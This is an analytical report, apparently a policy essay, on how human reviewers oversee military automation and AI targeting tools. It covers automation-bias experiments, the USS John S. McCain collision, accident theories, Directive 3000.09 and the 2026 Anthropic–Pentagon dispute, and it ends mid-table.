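When a student who is right 72% of the time disagrees with an adviser who answers at random, the adviser is right only 28% of the time, so switching is a mistake. If the adviser is right 90% of the time overall, it is right in 78% of disagreements, and the student should switch. The online volunteers rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and nobody told them during the task who had been right. Given those ratings, much of the switching made sense. Their mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was skilled, and a crew with a new targeting tool can easily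 do the same if nobody tells them how often it is wrong.

### Cadets, sonar operators and radiologists

Trained people might be harder to mislead. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the first survey. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. In only the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

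The cadets were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, which gave them less reason to take advice. But the gap in taking advice remained after adjusting for practice scores. The study can't separate the effect of military training from the effects of selection, classes on AI, or the three years between the surveys, when AI tools became far more common.

Kahn and her co-authors also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust far more common than over-trust. That figure looks inflated. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four in nine of these should have had an AI adviser, so there should have been about 524 AI-advised rounds in all. The study counts 516, so its total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was no advice to reject.

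The most realistic test comes from the US Navy. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 active-duty personnel formally trained to find threats on the sea floor. Each person searched real sonar images, with artificial targets added, in four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets about as accurately as systems now in service.

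While rested, the personnel found 79.4% of the main targets with the circles and 78.7% without them, so the software gave no measurable help. They accepted about 27% of the false circles and rejected about 22% of the correct ones. Neither figure rose clearly with fatigue. Their confidence in their own false alarms did rise, from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, and the Navy uses these ratings to decide what to send to investigate a contact. Nobody did the task without the software while exhausted, so the study can't show whether the circles protected people from fatigue. Each session also had only five main targets.

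These personnel accepted false suggestions much less often than Holbrook's students did, but they had up to three hours and could zoom in on every object, while the students had only their memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second. Some of the difference may come from the evidence and time each group had, which a designer can change more easily than people's character.

Expertise doesn't always protect people from following a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced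 ones. The 30% error rate in those 40 suggestions is high for a medical product, but lower than the 40% implied by Maven's reported accuracy in 2024.

Experience can even increase errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones, meaning they more often failed to act when the automation gave no warning. Neither the aircraft nor the drone experiments tested for that kind of error.

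*Robots in the moral loop* offers some evidence of healthy scepticism. In this field study, participants received advice on ethical military decisions from either a robot or a human. None of those in the robot group described following its advice blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality. But these findings rest on the participants' own written accounts, and people may distrust a machine's ethical advice while trusting it to identify objects.

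Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, argues in Military Times that giving a person no job except approving a machine's actions is a design failure. This may be too sweeping, because participants in the sonar study rejected nearly three-quarters of the false circles. But they were also searching the images themselves, which is a different job from approving a list. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing sergeants and mid-career officers next.

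### Rare faults, first suggestions and haste

Supervising a machine gets harder as the machine gets better. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a simulated radar-type display for infrequent signals, and their accuracy fell markedly within the first half hour. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* notes that researchers have reproduced this result many times. One study cited in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* found a 15% drop in detection after 30 minutes of a monotonous task. According to *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, the decline usually starts within 15 minutes and can start after eight minutes if the work is demanding.

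Psychologists have two main explanations: the body's arousal falls during a dull task, or sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource. The first would be a reason to make the work livelier, and the second a reason to shorten shifts.

People who supervise automation also learn that it is nearly always right. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* gives the extreme case of systems that fail once in ten million hours, whose operators come to underestimate the chance of error. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* lists slower responses by professional controllers when automation handles the routine work. Performance also suffers when people lose practice at deciding for themselves. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how passive supervisors struggle to find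 the source of a fault and choose a response once the automation fails.

A more accurate machine can still be safer overall. If it is wrong in a share *e* of cases and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, the share that gets through is

*e* × (1 − *c*).

In a hypothetical case, a machine is wrong in 10% of its proposals and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so 2% of proposals are errors that get through. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, but the reviewer gets bored and catches only 20% of the errors, that figure falls to 0.8%. Fewer errors get through, but the reviewer now stops two per thousand proposals instead of eighty. A commander who still counts human approval as a second safeguard is relying almost entirely on the machine's own accuracy.

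Anchoring, in which a first suggestion pulls later judgements towards it, can mislead even an alert reviewer. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the ranked list of possible matches that fingerprint examiners receive from a database. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first. An officer with a ranked list of targets could favour the top one in the same way.

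Time pressure adds to both problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing AI agents checked less when they were short of time, when the stakes seemed low, or when the agent had written more code than they could reasonably read.

### How many proposals can one person check?

The US Air Force's DASH experiments show how quickly software can produce work for people to review. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in the second experiment, staff wrote three attack plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, though not all of the AI's plans would have worked. In an Air Force article, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

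The number of people needed to check such output is

reviewers = proposals per hour × minutes per check ÷ 60.

The last column below assumes that the software passes on only its three best solutions to each of the 20 problems.

| Time per check | One reviewer checks per hour | Reviewers for 6,000 an hour | Reviewers for 60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 34 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 100 | 1 |
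| 5 minutes | 12 | 500 | 5 |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 1,500 | 15 |

One Israeli officer reported a review time of 20 seconds for each of Lavender's targets in Gaza, although Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of such short checks were probably wrong. The table also assumes that reviewers never rest. No headquarters would read all 6,000 solutions, so staff would realistically review a shortlist, but then the software's ranking determines which options they see.

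Improving the software can help more than adding reviewers. Henley reports that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. In a run of 6,000 recommendations, that would mean at least 1,200 fewer invalid ones. A reviewer reading one a minute would need 20 hours to get through that many.

The third experiment provides the strongest evidence for these tools. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that American, British and Canadian operators took about 19 minutes to produce options, 48% of which were viable. The AI systems took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were viable. At that rate, a reviewer who takes five minutes per plan sees a bad one about once every three hours, long after attention has usually begun to slip. The operators came to trust the tools more as they used them.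 Henley presents this as a success but doesn't report how many bad plans the operators caught. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that, after a later event in the series, the Air Force researcher Elizabeth Frost said good human-machine teams free up operators' mental resources. This helps with errors only if the operators use those resources to check the plans.

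### Remedies and what they cost

One way to prevent anchoring is to make people give their own answer before they see the machine's. The aircraft and drone experiments all did this, yet Holbrook's participants still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Those who changed their answers had been about 50% confident at first, and those who kept them about 66%. No group saw the machine's answer first, so the experiments can't show how much answering first helped, but they show that it isn't enough when people are unsure. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest requiring a pause for thought, or showing the machine's view only on request. Such measures reduced over-trust in an earlier study by other researchers, but the task was planning healthy meals.

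Reviewing is slower when the reviewer must commit to a judgment before seeing the machine's proposal. Suppose he needs one minute to check a proposal and another five to form an independent view first. He can then check ten proposals an hour instead of 60. If he formed an independent view first for only a random tenth of them, he could still check 40 an hour, and his headquarters would have a running measure of how often an independent person disagrees with the machine.

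Displaying the machine's reliability takes almost no time. The West Point cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Paying attention to a reliability label helps only if the label is true, and in this experiment the adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right.

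Explanations have a mixed record. In earlier experiments, people used an automated adviser more accurately when they had more information about how it worked. The improvement was 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* used that figure to plan a study of 73 students who chose uncrewed vehicles for 150 missions. Kahn and her co-authors warn, citing other research, that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation also takes time to read, and a hurried reviewer may assume that somebody has checked any answer that comes with one.

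Training probably helps, although the West Point comparison can't prove it. Very short courses could be counterproductive, because Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI followed it more than people with almost none. Crews also need to keep practising without the machine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that after hospitals introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, doctors detected growths less often in procedures without it, though other changes over the same period may have contributed. This practice takes up training hours but doesn't slow individual decisions.

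Another possibility is to plant known errors among the real proposals. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people caught hidden defects more often right after a visible failure, but the advantage shrank if a correct result came in between. Planted errors would therefore have to be frequent, but too many could backfire. Smith and colleagues cite a simulated drone task in which operators responded less well to alerts from a system with a high rate of false alarms. Planted targets would also need a binding lock, so that a reviewer who approved one by mistake could not send a weapon to it.

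## Whether the causes lie in design, complexity or organisation

Experiments on reviewers can measure how often a tired person misses a machine's error, but they can't explain why an armed force gave a tired person that job or why the screen was so hard to read. Four theories of accidents offer explanations, and they differ on which safeguards are worth having.

### Complexity

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the two properties that he thought made a system prone to disaster. One is interactive complexity, where parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, where a change in one part quickly affects the rest. In a system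 with both, small faults can combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, however careful its operators are.

Management can't fully solve the problem either, because tight coupling and complexity require conflicting forms of control. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time to consult, while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who know the equipment.

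On this theory a safeguard is one more part that can go wrong. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted. Suppose a system has *a* accidents a year, and a new safeguard would stop a share *s* of them but cause *b* new ones. It is worth adding only if

*b* < *s* × *a*.

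In a system with ten accidents a year, a lock that prevents 80% of them is worthwhile if it causes fewer than eight a year. If the system has only one accident in ten years, the same lock must cause fewer than one about every twelve years. Adding protection is therefore riskier when a system is already safe.

Perrow concluded that nobody should build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds parts. Engineers can also remove a hazard, loosen the links between parts or fit an interlock. They can limit the damage without predicting every cause, as shipbuilders do with lifeboats. This is a good response to Perrow's pessimism, but his warning about adding parts still stands.

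### Organisation

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, asked why some organisations that do hazardous work have so few disasters. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. Roberts classed an organisation as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. The researchers attributed this reliability to four factors: agreement that safety and performance both matter, a shared culture that lets people on the spot make decisions within a central structure, learning from near misses, and plenty of backups.

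If the causes are organisational, built-in safeguards alone won't help, because people still have to maintain them, understand them and judge when to override them. The Patriot crews who distrusted their screens and held fire in 2003 are good evidence for this view, since they had the same equipment as the crews who fired.

Dulac and colleagues object that the organisations in these studies were not running complex, tightly coupled systems. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, so they have time to correct a mistake. The carriers were at peace, and their captains could cancel flying in bad weather. La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini wrote that the people they studied "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which a crew with new targeting software does not. Leveson, one of the three critics, has a rival theory to promote, but their point about peacetime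 is serious, because peacetime removes operational stress. That point doesn't prove that good habits fail in war, and the critics found no statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and combat.

### Control

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Nancy Leveson calls for accident models that go beyond blame and include social and organisational causes as well as technical ones. Her systems approach treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers write down the limits that a system must never cross, such as a minimum distance between two ships. They then ask who or what enforces each limit, what commands it can give and what feedback it receives. The person or computer in control acts on a picture of the situation. If poor feedback makes that picture wrong, the controller may give a dangerous command, which a machine in perfect working order will carry out.

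The same questions apply to headquarters, which can't keep a ship within safe limits if nobody reports its faults. The launch lock on USS Gettysburg also seems to have failed because of poor feedback. On this view, when a safeguard was added matters less than whether it still enforces the limit when it is needed.

The approach is hard to refute, since almost any accident can be described as a failure to enforce some limit. It is more useful for finding a missing safeguard than for deciding which kind of cause is most common.

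### Procurement

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that the theories of complexity and organisation start the story too late. In *Machine Failing* he argues that they concentrate on what armed forces do with software after delivery, although contractors and procurement officials settle much of its safety years earlier. Military software has typically followed the waterfall model, in which officials fix the requirements and contractors then design, build, test and deliver in strict order. The people who will use it get a real say only near the end. Ding describes three routes from this process to an accident:

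1. **Confusing controls.** Developers who don't know the job build screens that mislead people under pressure. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings.
2. **Hidden weaknesses.** Developers don't learn how crews will really use the system, as when the Patriot battery at Dhahran ran for 100 hours.
3. **Known weaknesses that remain.** Users find a fault in late tests, when changing the design would cost too much.

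His best evidence for the first route concerns Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at its developer, RCA, had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier systems. In the mid-1970s he pressed unsuccessfully for a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which the crew of USS Vincennes misjudged in 1988. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the requirements document and then came for one meeting of a few hours. His managers' reasons included limited screen space and doubts about whether the radar could measure changes in altitude properly. Jaffe was recalling events from nearly fifty years earlier, but it is beyond dispute that the display was missing.

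A standing order to restart the computer regularly would have prevented the failure at Dhahran, so Ding is less convincing when he says that a better Army culture could not have done so.

He used process tracing, which means following the chain of events within a case and checking which theory predicted each step. He applied it to Vincennes, the Patriot incidents of 2003, the collision of USS John S. McCain in 2017 and the Kabul airlift of 2021. To make the test harder, he chose accidents that scholars often use to illustrate complexity or poor training. His sources were declassified documents, archived discussions among computer-safety experts, and interviews with developers and officials. The table adapts his summary of what each theory predicts.

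| | Complexity | Organisation | Procurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who matters most | The force operating the system | The force operating the system | Contractors and senior procurement officials |
| When the key decisions come | In design and later operation | After delivery, especially in training | When officials write the contract and requirements |
| How software contributes | It adds complexity and tightens links | Operators lack the training to manage it | Developers never got users' feedback |
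| What sets off the accident | An unexpected interaction | A mistake that the crew fails to contain | A predictable problem that nobody fixed |

The strongest evidence for Ding would be a known flaw that added no complexity and that training could not have overcome. Without such evidence, he looks for signs that procurement caused the complexity or poor training that other scholars blame.

If he is right, many fixes come too late because the design can no longer change. This is a reason to involve users early and update the software repeatedly, so that a safeguard added in the fifth version can still become part of the design. It doesn't justify specifying every safeguard at the start, as in the waterfall model.

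### The figure of 70 to 90 per cent

Ding writes that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions are made early, at the concept stage. He attributes this figure to one study of military aviation mishaps, and his note cites a 2012 book by Leveson and a 1984 report on buying aircraft by F.R. Frola and C.O. Miller. The figure is therefore more than forty years old and concerns aircraft. It is weak support for a claim about software, because Ding argues that hardware suits a step-by-step process better than software does. He also doesn't explain how the decisions were counted, so choosing touch screens for a warship could count the same as choosing the colour of one warning.

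Even an exact figure would describe decisions rather than accidents. Suppose designers make 80 of 100 safety decisions at the concept stage and get 2% of them wrong, while people under more pressure make the other 20 later and get 10% wrong. The expected number of mistakes is then 1.6 early and 2 late, so more than half come late. Early mistakes may still do more harm because they are harder to undo. The figure is a reasonable argument for careful early design, but it can't show that most accidents begin there.

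### The collision of USS John S. McCain

The destroyer McCain had no AI steering it and was not under attack. Its navigation system was ordinary software, with touch screens for steering and speed, that Northrop Grumman developed under a 2008 contract. The Navy wanted it partly because it let as few as three sailors run the bridge. A 2019 ProPublica investigation by Miller, Rose and colleagues reports that the system raised 63 alerts in August 2017 alone, mostly about steering and mostly soon fixed. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, no longer trusted the system, so he often ran it in backup manual mode, which gave him more direct control.

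In normal mode, steering passed from one console to another only after sailors at both had pressed a button. Backup mode removed this built-in, binding safeguard. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official report, says that backup mode was designed to let any station take control without permission. The designers wanted sailors elsewhere to be able to steer at once if an attack destroyed the bridge.

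Before dawn on 21 August 2017 the ship entered the crowded Singapore Strait at about 20 knots, in backup mode.

1. Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage steering and speed together. He ordered a sailor at the next console to take over the speed.
2. Somebody transferred the steering too, by mistake. A small green label on each screen named the console in control, but neither sailor noticed it. At 5:20:39 the helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The tanker Alnic MC was then less than 0.3 nautical miles away.
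3. The transfer had also unlinked the two propeller shafts. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the second sailor unknowingly slowed only the left shaft, and the ship turned harder to the left, towards the tanker.
4. A sailor at the stern pressed a red button that seized the steering. Somebody on the bridge then pressed another red button, thinking that it sent control to the stern, and took the steering back.
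5. The stern regained control at 5:23:27. At 5:23:58 the tanker hit the destroyer, killing ten sailors and injuring 48.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, mainly blamed organisational failures. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as a lack of effective Navy oversight. The use of backup mode also contributed. One of the board's 27 findings, reproduced in the boating magazine PassageMaker, is that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely.

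The Navy charged Sanchez with homicide, then dropped the charge, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The Navy also removed five senior commanders above him. Miller and colleagues found no consequences for anyone who had developed the system or put it on the ships.

### Four readings of the collision

The evidence for an organisational cause is strong. The chief petty officer who trained the bridge crew had received at most an hour of instruction, and the manual on board was three years out of date. The US Navy found that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, was properly trained to operate the console after a loss of steering. Ralph Soule, who has written about the collision from a high-reliability perspective, adds that the ship's qualification standard did not require sailors to demonstrate a transfer of control.

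Other ships provide a rough comparison. Two months earlier, USS Fitzgerald, from the same fleet but without the new system, had collided with a cargo ship, killing seven sailors. Destroyers with the new system had sailed since 2011 without a major accident. A fatal collision could therefore happen in that fleet without the software, and the software alone was not enough to cause one.

Ding also has good evidence. Those who modernised the bridge did not consult the Navy's own experts on designing equipment for people. The Navy surveyed crews only after the collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. But the case does not meet his strictest standard, because training could have overcome the flaw. The NTSB found that pressing the red button on the bridge when steering seemed lost would have restored control and probably avoided the collision. His fallback argument, that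 the way the Navy bought the system made good training harder, is better supported, because the controls differed from ship to ship and the instructions were poor.

Perrow's theory also explains more than Ding allows. The mistaken transfer or the unlinked shafts alone would have been fairly easy to correct. Together they made the ship turn left while an indicator showed the rudders pointing straight ahead, and the second-in-command remembered wondering, "Why are we turning?" He and Sanchez concentrated on the steering, which had given many false alarms. Earlier repairs had already made the system harder to rely on. In 2014 the Navy found that one component malfunctioned if it tracked more than 150 ships, and told sailors to delete some of the tracks.

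Applying Leveson's questions gives the most specific remedy. Only one console should have been able to steer, and everyone should have known which. In backup mode nothing enforced this, and the only feedback was the small label. Since the red button already let sailors at the stern take control in an emergency, the two-button check could have stayed on for transfers between neighbouring consoles on the bridge. Backup mode bypassed the steering computer, so this might have needed extra wiring. The check would have added a second or two and would probably have stopped the mistaken transfer, although two hurried sailors could still have confirmed it.

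Organisation is the best explanation for this fleet's repeated accidents, and design for the particular mistakes this crew made. The Navy eventually acted on both. It told captains to have one sailor steer and another control speed, the arrangement Sanchez was setting up when the crew made its mistakes, and later made captains certify that their crews could transfer control. It also planned to fit physical throttles and simpler screens to 32 existing destroyers over seven years. Ding sees no evidence that users will help with the redesign, but that seems too harsh because the redesign followed the survey of crews.

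### Updating software during the Kabul airlift

In August 2021 the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul. Planners in Qatar used Slapshot, a web-based tool, to give each aircraft a precise slot at an airport unused to such traffic. Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit, had developed Slapshot by giving users a basic working version early and revising it based on their feedback.

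On 24 August, Slapshot stopped loading properly. Colonel Brian Beachkofski, the unit's commander, gives the times in *Making the Kessel Run* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2022). A colleague stationed with the planners reported the fault at 2:49 a.m. in Boston, where the developers worked. The developers joined the call at 7:09 and confirmed the cause, a tenfold increase in missions within days. At 8:28 the software crashed completely. By 9:07 the team had doubled its computing capacity, and at 10:25 it added a feature that displayed the missions in smaller groups. At 4:06 p.m. the planners confirmed that it worked. Coleman's Air Force account, *Kessel Run's SlapShot saves lives*, dates the outage to 23 August and reports that loading times fell from between three and six minutes to about three seconds.

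The programme that Kessel Run replaced had delivered no code to users ten years after officials wrote its requirements in 2006. Kessel Run instead updated its software repeatedly with users. Ding recommends this approach, concluding that it reduces the risk of accidents. It made the repair to Slapshot quick, but it did not prevent the failure. Kessel Run already knew that Slapshot could not handle a large operation, and had planned the necessary changes but postponed them until the following summer. The failure therefore fits Ding's third route, in which a known weakness remains.

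The other theories can explain Kabul as well. Perrow would expect no disaster, because flight planning is loosely coupled. A slow web page delays a plan, and planners can go back to their old spreadsheets. Kessel Run also followed practices that high-reliability researchers recommend, such as placing staff beside the users and reviewing every outage without assigning blame. Ding replies that a 17-day operation left no time for continuous learning, but planners at that centre had used Slapshot for every mission since December 2019, so the unit had done much of its learning beforehand. Both detailed accounts also come from Kessel Run, which had reason to present its work favourably.

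Frequent updates can also introduce faults. Kessel Run released code every 3.3 hours on average, or about 2,650 times a year. If one release in a thousand introduced a serious fault, there would be nearly three such faults a year. Planners can tolerate that on a website that engineers usually repair within two hours, but a fault in a missile battery may do irreversible harm before anyone can fix it. Ding himself doubts that continuous delivery suits nuclear command and control.

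### A sample of four

Ding's cases are three accidents with waterfall software and one success with frequently updated software. Even if the development method made no difference, the only success would coincide with the only updated system by chance one time in four. He examined no accidents with updated software and no successes with waterfall software, although the process he blames for Patriot's mistakes in 2003 also produced the batteries that engaged all nine Iraqi missiles. When most military software is developed through one process, both good and bad results will come from that process.

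All four cases are American. Ding also counts the three Patriot incidents of 2003 as one case, arguing that they should share a cause if his theory holds, but this argument partly assumes what he is testing.

In process tracing, a single good document can settle what happened in a case. Ding's best document is a government audit of weapons testing. The audit's interviews took place before the Vincennes shootdown, so hindsight can't have influenced the answers. The audit found that crews in Aegis tests could predict roughly when and from where threats would come. This proves that the Navy tested Aegis too gently, but not that earlier advice from sailors would have saved the airliner.

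A fairer test would compare many systems, developed in both ways, over the same number of hours in use. The Navy is moving Aegis to more continuous software development, which may eventually allow a comparison on similar ships. Mistaken shootdowns like those by Vincennes and Gettysburg are too rare to compare, so researchers would have to count faults and near misses, which crews would have to report.

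## What military rules and AI contracts require

If procurement determines much of a system's safety, as Ding argues, then many safeguards depend on the rules and contracts that officials sign before soldiers see the software. These documents show what people had to do, but not whether they did it. Target validation was already compulsory before the Minab strike, and the Army's new battlefield network still reached a working prototype without a log of users' actions. A missing requirement is more informative, because nobody has to pay for a safeguard that no document requires.

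### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions and replaced a 2012 version. When the 2012 version came out, the Federation of American Scientists reported that its drafters had in mind causes of failure including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, lost communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks. All of these except cyberattacks appear in the Patriot and Aegis cases.

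The directive makes four main demands:

- **Design.** Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the wording that The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* quotes.
- **Testing.** Developers must verify the hardware and software rigorously and test the weapon in realistic conditions.
- **Limits.** The weapon must work as intended, stay within a set area, resist enemy manipulation and allow someone to stop it.
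- **Approval.** Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it qualifies for an exemption.

The first demand applies at the design stage, so it produces a built-in safeguard, but "appropriate" does not specify how strong that safeguard must be. A designer could meet the demand with a launch button, a veto, or just the choice of when to switch the weapon on. An official quoted by Breaking Defense in 2023 pointed out that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

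One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or mass attacks, which appears to describe Patriot and Aegis. This is sensible because a crew under missile attack has no safe state to retreat to. But it also exempts the weapons with the best-documented record of hitting friendly aircraft from the senior review, though not from the testing.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to ask Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or weakened human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker reviews risk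 friendly fire and civilian harm. The deadline was 3 September. It isn't clear that the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to what the rules require.

### Software that only recommends

The directive covers weapons but not decision-support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out. It therefore excludes Maven, which has probably influenced far more strikes than any fully autonomous American weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that policymakers have paid little attention to decision-support systems because a person still makes the final decision. The experiments on automation bias suggest that this is a weak reason to overlook them.

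At least three proposals aim to close the gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision-support systems, with careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage and legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system. The Cipher Brief's contributor, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, would apply the directive's testing standard to general-purpose models and approve each model only for specific jobs, never as "safe for government" in general.

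The CSIS idea would change the most. Testers would have to examine the steps from the database to the strike order, including how hurried reviewers respond to a warning, which a test of the model alone would miss. Such testing would still not have saved the school at Minab if the testers had used clean data. The idea also depends on definitions that nobody has settled. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons, and recommends using the pending update to tighten the terms.

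British rules already cover more systems. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's November 2024 policy on dependable AI, applies to AI across defence throughout its life, whether or not it is part of a weapon. It would cover a British equivalent of Maven. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, which is a step towards architecture-level accountability, though the officer answers for the organisation's use of AI and not for each strike. Like the American directive, JSP 936 is departmental policy, which the department can change without the legislature's approval.

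### Thirty days to field a new model

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 required the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release, but left the instructions for later (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so the board may be able to waive its testing rules.

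NSPM-11 repeated the one-month deadline in June. It also made one of its four pillars assurance, meaning evidence that a system is reliable, controllable and follows the law. But it named no office to provide that evidence and directed no money to the work. Kane and Chaudhry identified two offices that could do it. The Responsible AI Office has taken on the job in practice, but it lost staff this year to a resignation programme and an order to return to the office. The Pentagon's independent testing office, run by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, lost about half its staff in May 2025 and has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that nobody in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale the department needs, and that it relies on benchmarks from the companies selling the models.

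Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so he has a position to defend. The staff cuts are a matter of record, though, and a rough calculation supports the conclusion. To be 95% confident that a model makes a dangerous error in fewer than one case in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 varied cases without a single such error. If an expert takes five minutes to mark each case, that is

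3,000 × 5 ÷ 60 = 250 hours.

Three people could finish a narrow test in about two weeks, well within the 30-day deadline. But the Pentagon now has eight suppliers of these models for its most secret networks. If each releases a new model every three months, testers will have 32 models to test and 8,000 hours of marking a year, which is enough work for four or five people on a single task. Twenty tasks would need about 90 people, so the shortage of testers is a bigger problem than the deadline.

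Security approval is a separate check of whether software endangers the network that hosts it, and it can take 12 to 18 months. Kane and Chaudhry would make provisional approval the default for models that change often, as long as a second, independent check of what the model can do stays compulsory. That seems right, because a secure model can still misidentify a building.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

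In early 2026 a dispute over who sets the limits on military AI led to a lawsuit. Most of the detail comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of versions for national-security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

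In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's January strategy then required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

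Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The war on Iran began the next day, while Claude was still running inside Maven. In early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

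The Arms Control Association reports that other developers, including OpenAI, took the work. On 1 May the Pentagon went from one authorised supplier to eight on its most secret networks. They have presumably accepted "any lawful use", since the January strategy demands it and NSPM-11 orders the termination of contracts with companies that limit what the Pentagon can do. OpenAI had also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the Pentagon. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the business, called it "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Whether he was right depends on whether the layer can block a request or only record it, which the term "safety layer" doesn't specify.

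### Four places for a limit

The contract, the model's training, the software around the model, or the user's own procedure can limit what the model may do.

| Where the limit sits | Who can remove it | Whether it blocks anything | How anyone would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
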